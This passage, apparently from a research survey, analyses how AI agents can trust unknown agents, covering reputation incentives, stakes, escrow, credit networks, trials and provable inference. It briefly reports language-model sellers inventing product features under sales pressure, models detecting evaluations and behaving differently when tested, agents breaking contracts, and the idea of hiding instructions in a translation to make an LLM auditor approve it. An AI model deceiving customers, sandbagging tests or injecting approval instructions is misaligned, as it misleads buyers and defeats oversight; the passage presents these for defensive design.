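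The more successful agent is more dangerous here because θ is larger than f / (1 − β). For each dollar of business, the agent can steal 70 cents but expects future fees worth only 60 cents. If it cared more about the future, with a β of 0.95, those fees would be worth $1.20, and a better reputation would make the agent more reliable. An operator that expects to replace its agent within a few months has less reason to care about the agent's future fees, so its β is lower.

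A stake, which is a deposit the agent loses if it cheats, can change the result. Suppose the agent must deposit 10% of its business, and locking up that money costs it 3% of the deposit a month in lost returns. The agent with $10,000 of business would then lose $1,000 by cheating. Honesty would be worth $5,700 to it and cheating $5,551, so it would stay honest.

Gatta and colleagues find that when locking up money is expensive, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for agents with a lot of business, because it reduces the value of staying honest by more than it reduces the gain from cheating. This never makes an honest agent start to cheat when reputations barely change and the cost of locking up money stays within the limits they set. A larger stake also gives honest agents less reason to invest in quality, since each new customer brings them less profit. Gatta and colleagues therefore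 recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and suggest paying interest on it.

They also compare a cheat that must start again under a new name with one that keeps its old name and a lower rating. Cheating was generally less attractive when the agent had to start again, because it lost its whole record. In a real market, though, a cheat with access to free names could choose the better option.

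The model is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative. Gatta and colleagues have not yet fitted it to data from real agents. It also assumes that cheating always damages the agent's reputation. If customers discovered only half of the thefts, cheating would be more tempting than the condition implies. This matters for the Polish translator, because the company might never find out who sold its price list.

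### Ratings that come from payments

Anyone can write a fake review without buying anything, so a rating system could ignore reviews and use only payments. The simplest version counts how many customers have paid a provider, but an operator can inflate that count by sending money back and forth between its own wallets, which costs little more than the transaction fees.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by starting from the buyer's own purchases. Suppose the purchasing agent regularly pays a freight service, and another company pays both that service and a translator. Anduin treats the other company's payments to the translator as evidence in the translator's favour, and measures the strength of that evidence by how much money could flow along the route connecting the buyer to the translator. Buyers see different ratings because they start from different suppliers.

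For example, the purchasing agent has paid the freight service $4. Company A has paid $8 each to the freight service and the translator, and company B has paid $1 to each. The strictest of Anduin's three formulas gives the translator a score of 4, because it caps the total at what the purchasing agent has spent. The second formula treats each company separately and adds $4 for A to $1 for B, for a score of 5. The third gives the two companies a shared allowance of $8, twice what the purchasing agent spent, and A can use all of it, so the score is 8.

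A dishonest translator can create a thousand fake customers, but they count only if they pay suppliers that the purchasing agent already uses, and the translator doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that, under all three formulas, a fake provider's score cannot exceed what its operator has spent at real suppliers.

They tested the ratings on x402 payments. Their full dataset contains 66.1 million payments worth $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026. They calculated ratings from 90 days of payments and checked them against what buyers did in the next 30 days. Anduin's third formula ranked the provider a buyer chose next in first place for 22.8% of buyers, from lists that averaged 381 candidates. Ranking providers by their number of customers did so for 3.7%. Counting only customers who shared a supplier with the buyer did slightly better, at 23.2%, but was much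 easier to manipulate. Getting a fake provider to the top of every buyer's list cost $358 under that method and $8,259 under the third formula, or 20% of everything those buyers had spent.

The protection is weaker for any one buyer. The largest customer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of its list for $291. Across all buyers in the test, the attack cost about $10 per buyer. That may be enough to protect purchases that typically cost a cent, but it would not deter someone who could sell the machinery company's prices for $3,000.

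The test also measured what buyers chose next, which may differ from what was good for them, so a popular but careless provider would do well. The proof covers only providers that have never had honest customers. A translator that serves real customers well for a month earns a real score, which it can then exploit in the way Gatta and colleagues describe.

Anduin leaves many agents without a rating. A buyer that has never paid anyone sees no ratings, so Ramji and colleagues suggest that it start with a list of approved providers. A provider stays unrated until it has a customer who shares a supplier with the buyer, so a newcomer still needs customers to get the rating that would help attract them. Even when a buyer's next choice was an established provider, that provider was missing from the buyer's list of rated providers in 9.3% of cases. When several agents share a wallet, Anduin mixes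 up their histories.

The test covers only a small part of the market. Of 136,646 buyers, 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days, and 813 of those paid an established provider for the first time. Ramji and colleagues did this research at Circle, which issues the digital dollar that most x402 payments use, so the company would benefit if payment records became the usual basis for trust.

### Penalties when nobody can see the truth

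Payments show that somebody bought a service, but a marketplace may also want to punish sellers that deceive their customers. It usually cannot check every claim a seller makes, so it has to rely on complaints, which some deceived customers never make and some satisfied customers make by mistake.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this situation, called CARP. In each round, a seller's reputation falls by

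c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the share of customers who complain, r is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The marketplace ignores complaints up to a level τ, which it sets a little above the rate that honest sellers receive by mistake. In the experiments τ was 7.5%, so a seller with 7% complaints lost nothing. The term λr makes the penalty harsher for sellers with a high reputation, because customers check their claims less carefully and complain less often when deceived. With λ at 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same complaints as one with none.

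Yang and colleagues tested CARP in a simulated market with real product catalogues, where 30 language-model sellers wrote their own listings. When pressed to win sales, four models invented between 63% and 80% of the features they added, even when told to be honest. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, but lost 9% under a flat penalty on complaints and 4% under a rule based on the Beta count.

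The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest sellers' sales. By itself, it hardly changed how much the models lied. They lied much less only when Yang and colleagues also added a note to the seller's instructions, after its rating fell, telling it to reconsider what it had done. With a version of the note that stayed in place, invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for two commercial ones. A marketplace could add such a note to agents it runs, but an independent operator that profits from lying has no reason to do so.

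A seller that knows the rules can also lie rarely enough to stay below the penalty threshold τ. In the simulation, a perfectly calculating seller could mislead about 2.3% of buyers without penalty, or 8.8% if only 30% of deceived buyers complained. Language models that tried this strategy lied too much and lost their reputation.

For translation, the complaints might come too late. A company may not notice a mistranslated liability clause until a dispute a year later, and by then the translator could have served thousands of other customers. Rivals could also use Sybil identities to file false complaints, unless the marketplace accepts complaints only from customers who have paid. Sellers in the simulation kept the same identity throughout, but a real seller with a ruined rating could register again under a new name. To make the penalty last, the marketplace would need to charge an entry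 fee, require a stake or limit new names.

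## Limiting what a stranger can cost

A purchasing agent that cannot tell whether a translator is honest can still arrange the job so that a dishonest one would do little harm. The agent then needs to know less about the translator. Under the hiring rule, if a failure would lose 10 times the fee instead of 100 times, the translator needs a record of two clean jobs instead of 20. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) argues that limits on agents are useful because they let a principal safely delegate a wider range of actions.

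On the Polish contract, the company could lose the $30 fee, the $3,000 that a bad translation could cost, and the confidentiality of its prices. Most available tools protect the fee far better than they protect the other two.

### Passing on fewer permissions

Suppose the contract is on the company's file server, and the purchasing agent holds a token that lets it read the whole contracts folder for a day. If it gave the translator that token, the translator could read every contract. Tomašev and colleagues recommend privilege attenuation, which means passing on only the permissions that a subtask needs. The purchasing agent would issue a narrower token that lets the translator read that one file, but not change it, until 3 p.m. If the translator then hired a legal specialist, it would narrow the token again to the pages with the liability clauses.

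The OAuth tokens that most services use do not allow this. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, says that only the server that issues a token can narrow its permissions. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder add restrictions that later holders cannot remove. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an agent could restrict a macaroon to one task, address or recipient, or limit how long and how often it can be used.

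Researchers disagree about where to use macaroons. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends macaroons and a similar format called Biscuits for decentralised networks, because the holder can narrow them without contacting the issuer. *AIP* considers macaroons suitable mainly within a single organisation or group whose members trust everyone who checks the tokens.

Whoever receives a narrowed token has to check the whole chain behind it. In the design that *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes, the file server would start with the specialist's token and work back through the translator and the purchasing agent to the company. At each step it checks the signature, confirms that the permission is no wider than the one it was derived from, and makes sure nobody has revoked the token. The company can therefore cut off everyone further down the chain by revoking one token. But the server needs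 current information about every token in the chain, because it cannot rely on an earlier successful check.

Tomašev and colleagues propose automating revocation, so that a sudden drop in an agent's reputation immediately cancels its tokens and any it has passed on to other agents. This could backfire where ratings are cheap to fake, because a rival could spend a few cents on bad reviews and cut off an honest translation agent halfway through a job.

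A server is also limited to enforcing restrictions it can check. It can refuse to open a file after 3 p.m., but it cannot enforce "use this for translation only". An attacker might trick an agent into misusing a permission it legitimately holds, a weakness known as the confused deputy problem. The translator also keeps anything it copied before its token expired.

### Capping spending and raising the cap

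A spending cap works best when the agent cannot change it. In the *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), the principal sets a cap, and the agent's wallet enforces a separate limit. An attacker who took over the agent could spend no more than the wallet allowed.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) applies hard limits to other resources too, and automatically stops an agent that exceeds its budget. But a budget is hard to estimate in advance. A translator could use its whole budget on 38 of 40 pages and leave the contract unfinished.

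A cap on each payment is not enough against Sybil identities. If the purchasing agent may pay any stranger up to $30, an operator posing as 100 translators could collect $3,000. A daily cap on payments to all strangers combined would stop this, but once the agent reached it, honest strangers would have to wait until the next day.

The company can start with a low limit for each stranger and raise it after good work. Tomašev and colleagues call this graduated authority, and suggest capping transaction values and requiring oversight for low-trust agents. If the limit starts at $100 and doubles after every good job, a translator's limit passes $3,000 after five jobs. If it rises by $30 each time, that takes 97 jobs. The slower schedule makes a patient cheat work longer before a large theft, but it delays an honest translator just as much.

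All these caps limit what the company pays, but not what it loses if it signs a mistranslated contract. It can limit that loss by also restricting which contracts a new translator may handle.

### Holding payment in escrow

With escrow, a third party or a program holds the buyer's money until somebody accepts the work. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for agents to do this on Ethereum. The purchasing agent would create a job that names the translator, an evaluator and a deadline. Once the two agents agreed on a price of $30, the purchasing agent would pay it into a smart contract. The translator would then submit a reference to its finished work, such as a hash.

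From that point, only the evaluator can accept or reject the work. If it accepts, the program pays the translator. If it rejects, the purchasing agent gets its money back. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund. The purchasing agent cannot withdraw the money at will once the translator has started, which protects the translator too.

Escrow barely lowers the trust threshold for the contract. If the company pays only for good work, the required chance of success falls from 95.45% to 95.41%, because the $30 it saves on a failure is small compared with the $3,000 it could still lose. Where the fee is the only thing at risk, escrow lowers the threshold from 50% to 44%. It may also improve the translator's work, since a translator that expects bad work to be rejected has less reason to submit it.

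### Who decides whether the work was good

Under ERC-8183, the purchasing agent can act as its own evaluator, but then it could read the translation, reject it and keep both the text and the money. Using an outside evaluator removes that incentive but adds another party to trust. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can accept or reject work arbitrarily, and the draft has no procedure for disputes. The translator also goes unpaid if the evaluator doesn't respond before the deadline.

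The *Agentic Settlement Protocol* relies on the seller's own order system to decide whether the seller delivered and how much it should refund. This is convenient for a hotel booking, where the hotel's records show whether the guest has a room, but it gives the buyer little protection from a dishonest seller. The protocol allows an arbiter to settle challenges but doesn't require one.

For some work, a program can be the evaluator. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested ERC-8183's escrow with jobs whose only correct answer was a document's digital fingerprint. It compared three ways of approving submissions before the deadline, using 12 bad submissions and 16 good ones made for the test.

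| Who approves the work | Bad submissions paid | Good submissions paid |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator, at its own discretion | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The evaluator, but only if the answer passes a programmed check | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The programmed check, which the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The programmed check stopped the bad payments, but honest providers got all their money only when they could start the check themselves. Sun and colleagues chose the cases to expose weaknesses, so the counts show what the design allows but don't measure how often evaluators misbehave.

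No program can check a legal translation so simply, and a language model that evaluates one will make mistakes. Sun and colleagues had 14 models judge 120 answers to users' requests, of which human raters had scored 48 as good enough. The smallest Qwen3.5 model in the test approved 57 of the 72 poor answers and missed four of the 48 good ones. A larger one approved 19 poor answers and missed 19 good ones, and Qwen3.6 Plus approved 16 poor answers and missed 25 good ones. Some of these errors were close calls, because the cutoff between poor and good answers fell between two neighbouring scores.

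More evaluators did not reliably help. Adding a third model to a pair that had approved 17 poor answers reduced the number to 13 if all three had to agree, but doubled it to 34 if a majority was enough. One reason a group may disappoint is that its members make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues use a standard formula for how many independent evaluators a group of n is worth, when ρ is the correlation between their errors:

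n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, ten evaluators are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no group is ever worth more than two.

Evaluators may also be corrupt. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes how a provider could bribe an evaluator, secretly run the evaluator, fill the pool of evaluators with Sybil identities, or slip its own evaluator into a job while the buyer is setting up the job. A contributor to the forum discussion of *ERC-8183* proposes assigning evaluators at random and making each put up a deposit that it loses for bad judgments.

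Sun and colleagues work out how large that deposit must be. If a cheat gains g from a false approval, needs t evaluators to approve, and each one that does so has a chance q of losing its deposit, the deposit must exceed

g / (tq)

Suppose a translator needs one evaluator's approval to collect $30 for worthless work, and so could offer a bribe of up to $30. If an evaluator has a one in two chance of losing their deposit for a false approval, the deposit must exceed $60 to make taking the bribe unprofitable. If the chance is only one in 20, which is more plausible for a translation that few people can check, the deposit must exceed $600. Even then, a translator could collect the money without a bribe by writing a bad translation that fools honest evaluators.

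### Requiring a stake from the translator

The company could also ask the translator for a stake. To be a deterrent, the stake multiplied by the chance of losing it must exceed the gain from cheating. If a competitor would pay $3,000 for the price list and there is a 10% chance that anyone traces the leak, the translator needs a stake of more than $30,000, or 1,000 times its fee.

A stake doesn't protect clients if the translator pledges it to many of them at once. If the translator sold the secrets of 20 clients for $3,000 each, it would gain $60,000 and could lose only its $30,000 stake. Each job would need its own stake, so a busy translator would have to lock up much more money.

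Mistaken penalties may cost honest agents more than locking up the money does. With a 1% chance of wrongly losing $30,000, an honest translator would lose $300 per job on average, ten times what it earns. If the forfeited money went to the client, the client would have a reason to make false accusations. Destroying the money would remove that incentive but leave a real victim without compensation.

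The operator has to provide the stake, because punishing the agent itself may achieve nothing. *Agent Contracts* points out that many language-model agents exist for a single task, after which their operators discard them.

### AgentValve's network of credit lines

Caps and stakes apply to one agent at a time, so an operator with many identities could get around them. In AgentValve, Zhang and colleagues limit the total that a group of dishonest agents can take. They represent trust as a network in which each agent extends credit lines of fixed size to agents it trusts. A payment goes through only if one or more paths of credit lines from the buyer to the seller have enough spare capacity to cover it.

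Suppose the machinery company has a $40 line to a freight service, which has a $30 line to the translator. The company can pay the translator $30, because both lines on the path can cover that amount. The money goes straight to the translator, and AgentValve reserves $30 on each line so that no other payment can use it. What happens next depends on the company's feedback:

- If it is satisfied, both lines recover their full capacity and the company gains a direct $30 line to the translator.
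- If it gives neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, both lines recover and no new line appears.
- If it reports bad work, both lines permanently shrink by $30, which leaves $10 on the first and nothing on the second.

AgentValve prevents other buyers from losing money through the same credit. Unlike escrow, it does not return the company's $30 after bad work.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the limit with two honest agents and a cheat that controls four Sybil identities. Two credit lines lead from the honest side to the dishonest side, each with a capacity of 10. Every payment from an honest agent to any of the cheat's identities has to cross one of those two lines. Once the cheat has received 20, both lines are full and AgentValve rejects the next payment. The cheat can create thousands more identities and give them lines of 1,000 to each other, but this adds no capacity to the two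 lines from the honest side, so at any moment the honest agents can lose at most 20.

The idea comes from Bazaar, a 2011 system for online marketplaces with a central operator. AgentValve runs as a program on a blockchain, so it can reserve credit for many simultaneous payments without one company controlling the market. Software outside the blockchain searches for a path, and the program checks the path before releasing the money.

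#### How newcomers get their first credit

A new translator has no incoming credit lines, so nobody can pay it. It can get its first line from a trust root, which AgentValve's designers choose at the start. The translator pays a non-refundable fee equal to the size of the line, so a $30 line costs $30, and nobody has to approve the translator individually. A new buyer can also make its first payment through a trust root.

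This makes entry much cheaper than the $3,000 fee that would deter a translator from stealing $3,000 under a free name, because a newcomer that pays $30 can at first steal only $30. A cheat gains nothing by splitting the fee among Sybil identities, since each dollar of credit costs a dollar. Each trust root also has a limited budget for new credit lines, which controls how quickly total credit can grow.

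Limits rise with good conduct because each payment a buyer approves adds the same amount to the buyer's direct line to the seller. After 100 satisfactory $30 translations, the company's direct line to the translator would be $3,000. A translator that planned to cheat could wait until then and try to take all of it in one payment.

Dishonest buyers can also attack the network by sending payments along paths through honest agents and then falsely reporting bad work, which destroys credit between those agents. They first have to pay honest sellers and approve the work, because that is the only way they gain lines into the honest part of the network. AgentValve also limits the number of lines in a path. If the limit is six, dishonest buyers can destroy at most $5 of honest credit for every dollar they pay honest sellers.

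#### What the tests found

Zhang and colleagues used payments between owners of registered agents on Ethereum from January to August 2026 to build a test network of 1,055 owners and 1,628 credit lines. They marked five areas of the network as dishonest and added up to 10,000 Sybil identities to each. The amount at risk stayed the same however many identities they added. Under two simpler rules, which raised spending limits as total positive feedback or reported sales rose, the amount at risk grew 10,000-fold. The result follows from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software does what the proof requires.

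The blockchain charges for every payment. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a common payment, one over a single direct line, at $0.04 to $0.21. The other costs here come from applying the same prices to their measurements.

| Payment | Cost |
|---|---|
| Over one direct line | $0.04–$0.21 |
| New buyer's first payment, through a trust root | $0.04–$0.20 |
| Over a path of four lines | $0.07–$0.36 |
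| Over a path of eight lines | $0.11–$0.56 |
| Over eight separate paths of eight lines each | $0.67–$3.36 |

In the Ethereum data, 87% of payments were between a buyer and seller that had dealt with each other before, so a direct line is the most common case. A stranger usually needs a longer path. Feedback adds 1 to 7 cents. These costs are small for a $30 translation but too high for most x402 purchases, which average a few cents.

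Finding a path is a bigger obstacle for strangers. In the Ethereum network, only 1.8% of possible buyer–seller pairs had any path between them. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments of about $12 or less between connected pairs. The lines were too small for 44 of these payments, and only 50 went through even with up to eight paths of ten lines each. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six lines each, all 100 payments succeeded under the same limits. AgentValve could therefore work well in a dense market, but today it would reject nearly all strangers.

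#### What AgentValve assumes

The guarantee depends on honest trust roots. A corrupt one could give unearned credit to agents it favors, and every buyer with a path through it would be exposed. The designers also have to choose the trust roots, so AgentValve does not settle who should vouch for agents.

The limit caps how much a stranger can take at any one moment, but not the total it can take over time. If a buyer fails to notice bad work before the deadline, AgentValve treats the payment as neutral and restores the credit, so the cheat can use it again. A translator that paid $30 to enter could take $30 from each of dozens of buyers before anyone notices a mistranslated clause. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to complain but would tie up credit that honest agents need.

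AgentValve also counts only payments, so its limit of 20 in the example would not cover the $3,000 the company loses by signing a bad contract or the value of its leaked prices.

### Agreements that agents write for themselves

Escrow and credit lines follow rules people write in advance. ARIA funded a project by Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa to find out whether agents that do not trust each other can write their own rules. In an ARIA interview, *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro reports that two agents could negotiate useful agreements and enforce them as smart contracts on a blockchain. He says agents can finish negotiations in seconds that might take people months or years. The team hopes to extend the method to groups of up to 1,000 agents. Marro does not say how often the negotiations succeeded or what they cost.

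Other experiments suggest why agents need this enforcement. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents broke contracts when it suited them. They also negotiated worse deals than a simple program that conceded gradually, and left out terms for events that might change the deal. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents bargained over contracts that ranged from plain language to formal terms, and did poorly when the two sides had unequal positions. Smart contracts can prevent breaches, but they can also bind an agent to terms it negotiated badly.

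For the translation, the two agents could write a program that pays $30 if a file arrives by 4:30 p.m. and otherwise gives the job to a named backup. Tomašev and colleagues suggest such backup clauses, and want contracts to compensate the delegatee if the delegator cancels. The program can confirm that a file arrived on time. But *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a blockchain cannot determine whether a language model's reasoning is correct, so the agents would still need an evaluator to judge the translation.

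### Poor newcomers, large jobs and leaked data

Stakes favour operators with money. An excellent translator without $30,000 to stake loses the job to a mediocre one that has it. AgentValve matches the entry fee to the credit, so a poor newcomer can begin with small jobs. Escrow requires no deposit from the translator, which only has to wait for its pay. An insurer could provide the stake for a fee, but it would have to judge the newcomer itself and would probably charge most for those with no record.

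Low caps rule out large jobs, including some of the most valuable ones. A company can sometimes split a large job among several strangers. This works for 40 independent product descriptions but less well for a 40-page contract, where one mistranslated clause can cost the full $3,000 whoever translated it, and where translators may use different words for the same term. A job the company cannot divide still requires a translator with a good record, a reliable check or a person's approval.

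Leaked data is the hardest loss to limit, because a refund does not make the prices secret again. Tomašev and colleagues propose insurance against accidental leaks, but it pays only if someone discovers the leak and can put a value on the damage. They also describe encryption methods that let an agent compute on data without seeing it, but these take considerable computing power. For the Polish contract, removing the prices first takes less. If the translator needs to see the prices to do the work, the company has to find a translator it can trust with them or use its own sub-agent.

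## Testing the stranger and checking its work

The purchasing agent can give the Polish translator sample work with known answers before sending the contract. This tests whether the translator understands legal Polish, which caps and escrow do not reveal. The agent can also check the finished translation, or ask for proof of how the translator produced it.

### What a trial costs

*MonoScale* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial for systems in which one agent, the router, splits up tasks and assigns the parts to other agents. When a new agent joins, a language model reads its card and writes roughly 50 tasks to test the agent's likely strengths and weaknesses. The router tries four plans for each task. The system then turns the successes and failures into notes on when to use the new agent and when to avoid it. The trial takes 10 to 15 minutes and costs about $19.50 per agent.

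These trials raised scores on GAIA, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks. A router that took on new agents without trials scored 44.8% with three agents and 42.4% with ten, while the same router with trials scored 55.2% with ten. The notes on failures mattered most, and the score fell to 40.0% without them.

In another test, Shao and colleagues added broken agents with convincing descriptions. One described itself as an elite programmer but could not run any code, and another's search tools always returned errors. Performance fell sharply when the router used Gemini 3 Pro with no trials to learn from, but held steady when the router used a much weaker model with notes from trials. A trial can therefore expose an agent whose card is wrong, although these agents did not try to pass the trials.

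The $19.50 pays for the language model behind agents that the researchers ran themselves. An outside translator would also charge for its work, and 50 contracts at $30 each would cost $1,500. The purchasing agent could instead send 50 single pages, which at the same rate would cost 75 cents each, or $37.50 in total. If the translator did each page four times, the total would be $150. But $150 is also the most the company could gain on one contract by replacing its own sub-agent with a perfect translator.

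Under the Beta count, 50 correct pages give a 98.1% chance that the next page is right, but only a 56% chance that the next 40 are all right. To reach the 95.5% that the company requires before using a contract unchecked, the translator would have to complete 839 pages without a mistake, at a cost of $629. Testing a translator on ordinary pages is therefore an expensive way to establish that it is reliable enough for one contract.

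Harder tasks can reveal more per dollar. The purchasing agent might choose clauses that translators often get wrong, such as those that limit liability. Evidence on whether tailored tasks work better is mixed. With ten agents, Shao and colleagues got 55.2% from tailored tasks and 48.5% from generic ones, but with five agents the generic tasks did slightly better. Their method also discards any task that is failed in all four runs, because it may be unsolvable, and this could remove the tasks on which a new agent always fails.

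A $19.50 trial costs as much as nearly 500 four-cent purchases, so it makes sense only for larger or repeated jobs, or when buyers share the results. Sharing seems feasible, because one router's notes also helped a router built on a different model. The second router scored 58.8% with ten agents when it used the borrowed notes, compared with 62.4% when it used its own. A marketplace that tested each version of a translator once for 100 buyers would spend about 20 cents per buyer, plus the translator's fees.

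### Why a stranger may pass the test and fail later

A fixed set of test tasks can leave out conditions an agent meets in real work. Shao and colleagues warn that an agent may seem usable during its trial but fail once deployed. A translation agent tested on single pages might lose track of a term defined on page 2 by the time it appears on page 37.

A dishonest operator can also run tests on its best model and switch to a cheaper one for the contract. It could identify a likely test from the pattern of requests, such as fifty short jobs from a new buyer within a few minutes. The model may also recognise a test. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models detected that researchers were evaluating them and adjusted their performance on the evaluations, while behaving differently elsewhere.

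One defence is to hide the test inside real work. The purchasing agent could mix five pages with known translations into the 40-page contract. If the translator does half of all pages carelessly, it has a 97% chance of spoiling at least one of the five. If it spoils only one page in 40, the chance is 12%. Hidden pages will therefore usually reveal widespread carelessness but will probably miss a single bad clause.

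### Checking the result

Automated tests make code easy to check, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to test. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a malicious agent can deliver working code with a hidden weakness to exploit later. A formal proof, which another program can check, covers every case, but only for the properties listed in the specification.

Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent splits a task until it can check each part, and delegates only the parts it can verify precisely. The agreement with the delegatee specifies each check before work begins.

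For the Polish contract, the purchasing agent could compare dates and quantities with the original, ask for a list of defined terms, and check that the translation uses each term consistently. These checks can't settle the legal meaning of some clauses, which no program can confirm. The translation may also be wrong even if every clause passes, because two clauses can each read correctly but contradict each other. The chance of an error also grows with length. If each of 40 pages independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole contract has only a 67% chance.

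#### Having several agents do the same work

The company could hire three translators and compare their work on specific points, such as who pays if a delivery is late, since good translations differ in wording. If each translator gets such a point wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, at least two of the three are wrong only 0.7% of the time.

But translators that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, as evaluators do. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, three translators are worth only 1.5 independent ones. Shao and colleagues tested systems with broken agents and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, but the extra attempts didn't reliably make up for the broken agents. Two more translators would also cost another $60, and three operators instead of one could leak the text.

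Tomašev and colleagues describe a version with incentives, in which several agents do the work and those that give the majority answer share a reward. This encourages honest work if each agent expects the others to be right. But if most agents use the same cheap model and it gets the answer wrong, an agent that finds the correct answer loses money by giving it.

#### Outside auditors

An auditor can check work that the delegator lacks the expertise or permission to judge. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using a specialised agent, a certified human expert or a panel as the auditor. To keep costs down, they would accept work unless the delegator challenges it before a deadline and puts up a deposit equal to the delegatee's. Only disputes that software can't settle would go to a panel. The delegator would save the cost of routine audits, but would have to notice bad work before the deadline.

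The auditor is one more party to trust, but the company can vet it once and use it many times. If the auditor is a language model, the translator could hide text in the translation that instructs the auditor to approve it.

According to Xiong and colleagues, ERC-8004's validation registry is meant to make such verdicts public, including those a validator reaches by repeating the computation or checking a proof.

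#### Tasks that resist checking

For some tasks, none of these methods gives a clear answer. When success is a matter of taste, as in logo design, Tomašev and colleagues expect a person to specify what they want and give repeated feedback. An auditor of open-ended research might have to redo most of the work to find out whether an agent missed something. It may take a year to find out whether a business forecast was right.

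It is also hard to check that something is absent, such as a leak of the price list or a hidden weakness in a complex program.

A strict contract-first rule would forbid an agent to delegate any of these tasks. Tomašev and colleagues are less strict elsewhere in their framework, where hard-to-verify tasks require a highly trusted delegatee or expensive supervision. Strangers lack that trust by definition, so these tasks are the least suitable to give them.

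### Proving which model ran

The translator might advertise a strong model and use a weaker one to save money. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users today can't check whether a reply came from the model the provider named. A cryptographic proof of inference lets them check. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). For each reply, the provider proves that running those weights on the given input produces that output. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

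Such proofs used to be practical only for small models. They now work for large ones, though they still take far longer than running the model.

| System | Model tested | What one proof covers | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | A complete run | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | Every token of a reply | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | By default, one token that follows a stretch of text | About 111 tokens of text per second |
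| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | A random sample of the steps | 450 seconds |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports the zkLLM time, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports the Sable and FlashProve figures. The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so their times are not directly comparable.

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, needs 71 to 93 times what an ordinary fast server needs to process the same text, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports 70 to 95 times.

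Suppose the translator handles the contract in 15 requests of 4,096 tokens each. At Sable's rates, the proofs would cost 96 cents, about 3% of the $30 fee, and take 23 minutes on one graphics processor. They could be ready before the supplier's offer expires. For a typical x402 purchase of a few cents, a single 6.4-cent proof would cost more than the service.

Each system makes compromises. A Sable proof is about 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens and takes 19 seconds to check. It is not zero-knowledge, and after about 19,000 proofs an observer could reconstruct the model's weights. Solberg therefore intends it for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve keeps the weights secret and has smaller proofs, about 19 megabytes, but it doesn't check the random choices a model makes when it samples its words. A provider could also cut a reply short and still prove the part it sent.

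Both systems also require the provider to run a special version of the model. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, whose results can vary slightly with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. These small differences can change a token, which can alter all the text after it. Sable uses exact integer arithmetic instead. On a standard text, the integer version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two newer models scored less than two percentage points below the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

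Checking only part of the computation takes less time. The scheme in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals one path through the network, which the client checks in about 12 milliseconds. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that its scheme adds 0.97% to the time of a ten-second run of LLaMA2-13B, and that checking adds another 0.12%.

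Song combines sampling with zero-knowledge techniques and leaves the provider's normal software in place. If a share σ of the computation is bad and the proof covers k random samples, the chance of catching the provider is

1 − (1 − σ)^k

At the default settings, a proof has 315 samples in three groups. A provider could do slightly less than half of the work badly, or replace slightly less than half of the words, and still pass every time. Lowering the tolerated share from half to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and makes a proof about 6.6 times as expensive. Song chose the defaults to catch providers that switch to a cheaper model for a whole reply, but they would not protect the company from a provider that changed one clause.

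Even a complete proof that a model ran faithfully does not show that the model is reliable. The proof also does not cover what the translator found in an online dictionary, or what its operator did with the text afterwards. Its main benefit to a buyer may be to tie an agent's record to a particular model. If the translator completed its 41 good jobs with one set of weights, the purchasing agent can confirm that the same weights produced the next translation.

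### Secure hardware

A secure processor runs a program in an area designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering it. The chip measures the program's code and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The purchasing agent can compare this measurement with that of a program it trusts. If they match, it sends the contract encrypted so that only that program can read it.

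A secure processor runs the model directly, which avoids the heavy computation of a cryptographic proof. ARIA considers this approach practical already, though its guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. It suggests using secure hardware now when little is at stake, or as one protection among several. For more serious cases, it suggests cryptography where the proof is simple or the parties can tolerate the extra computation.

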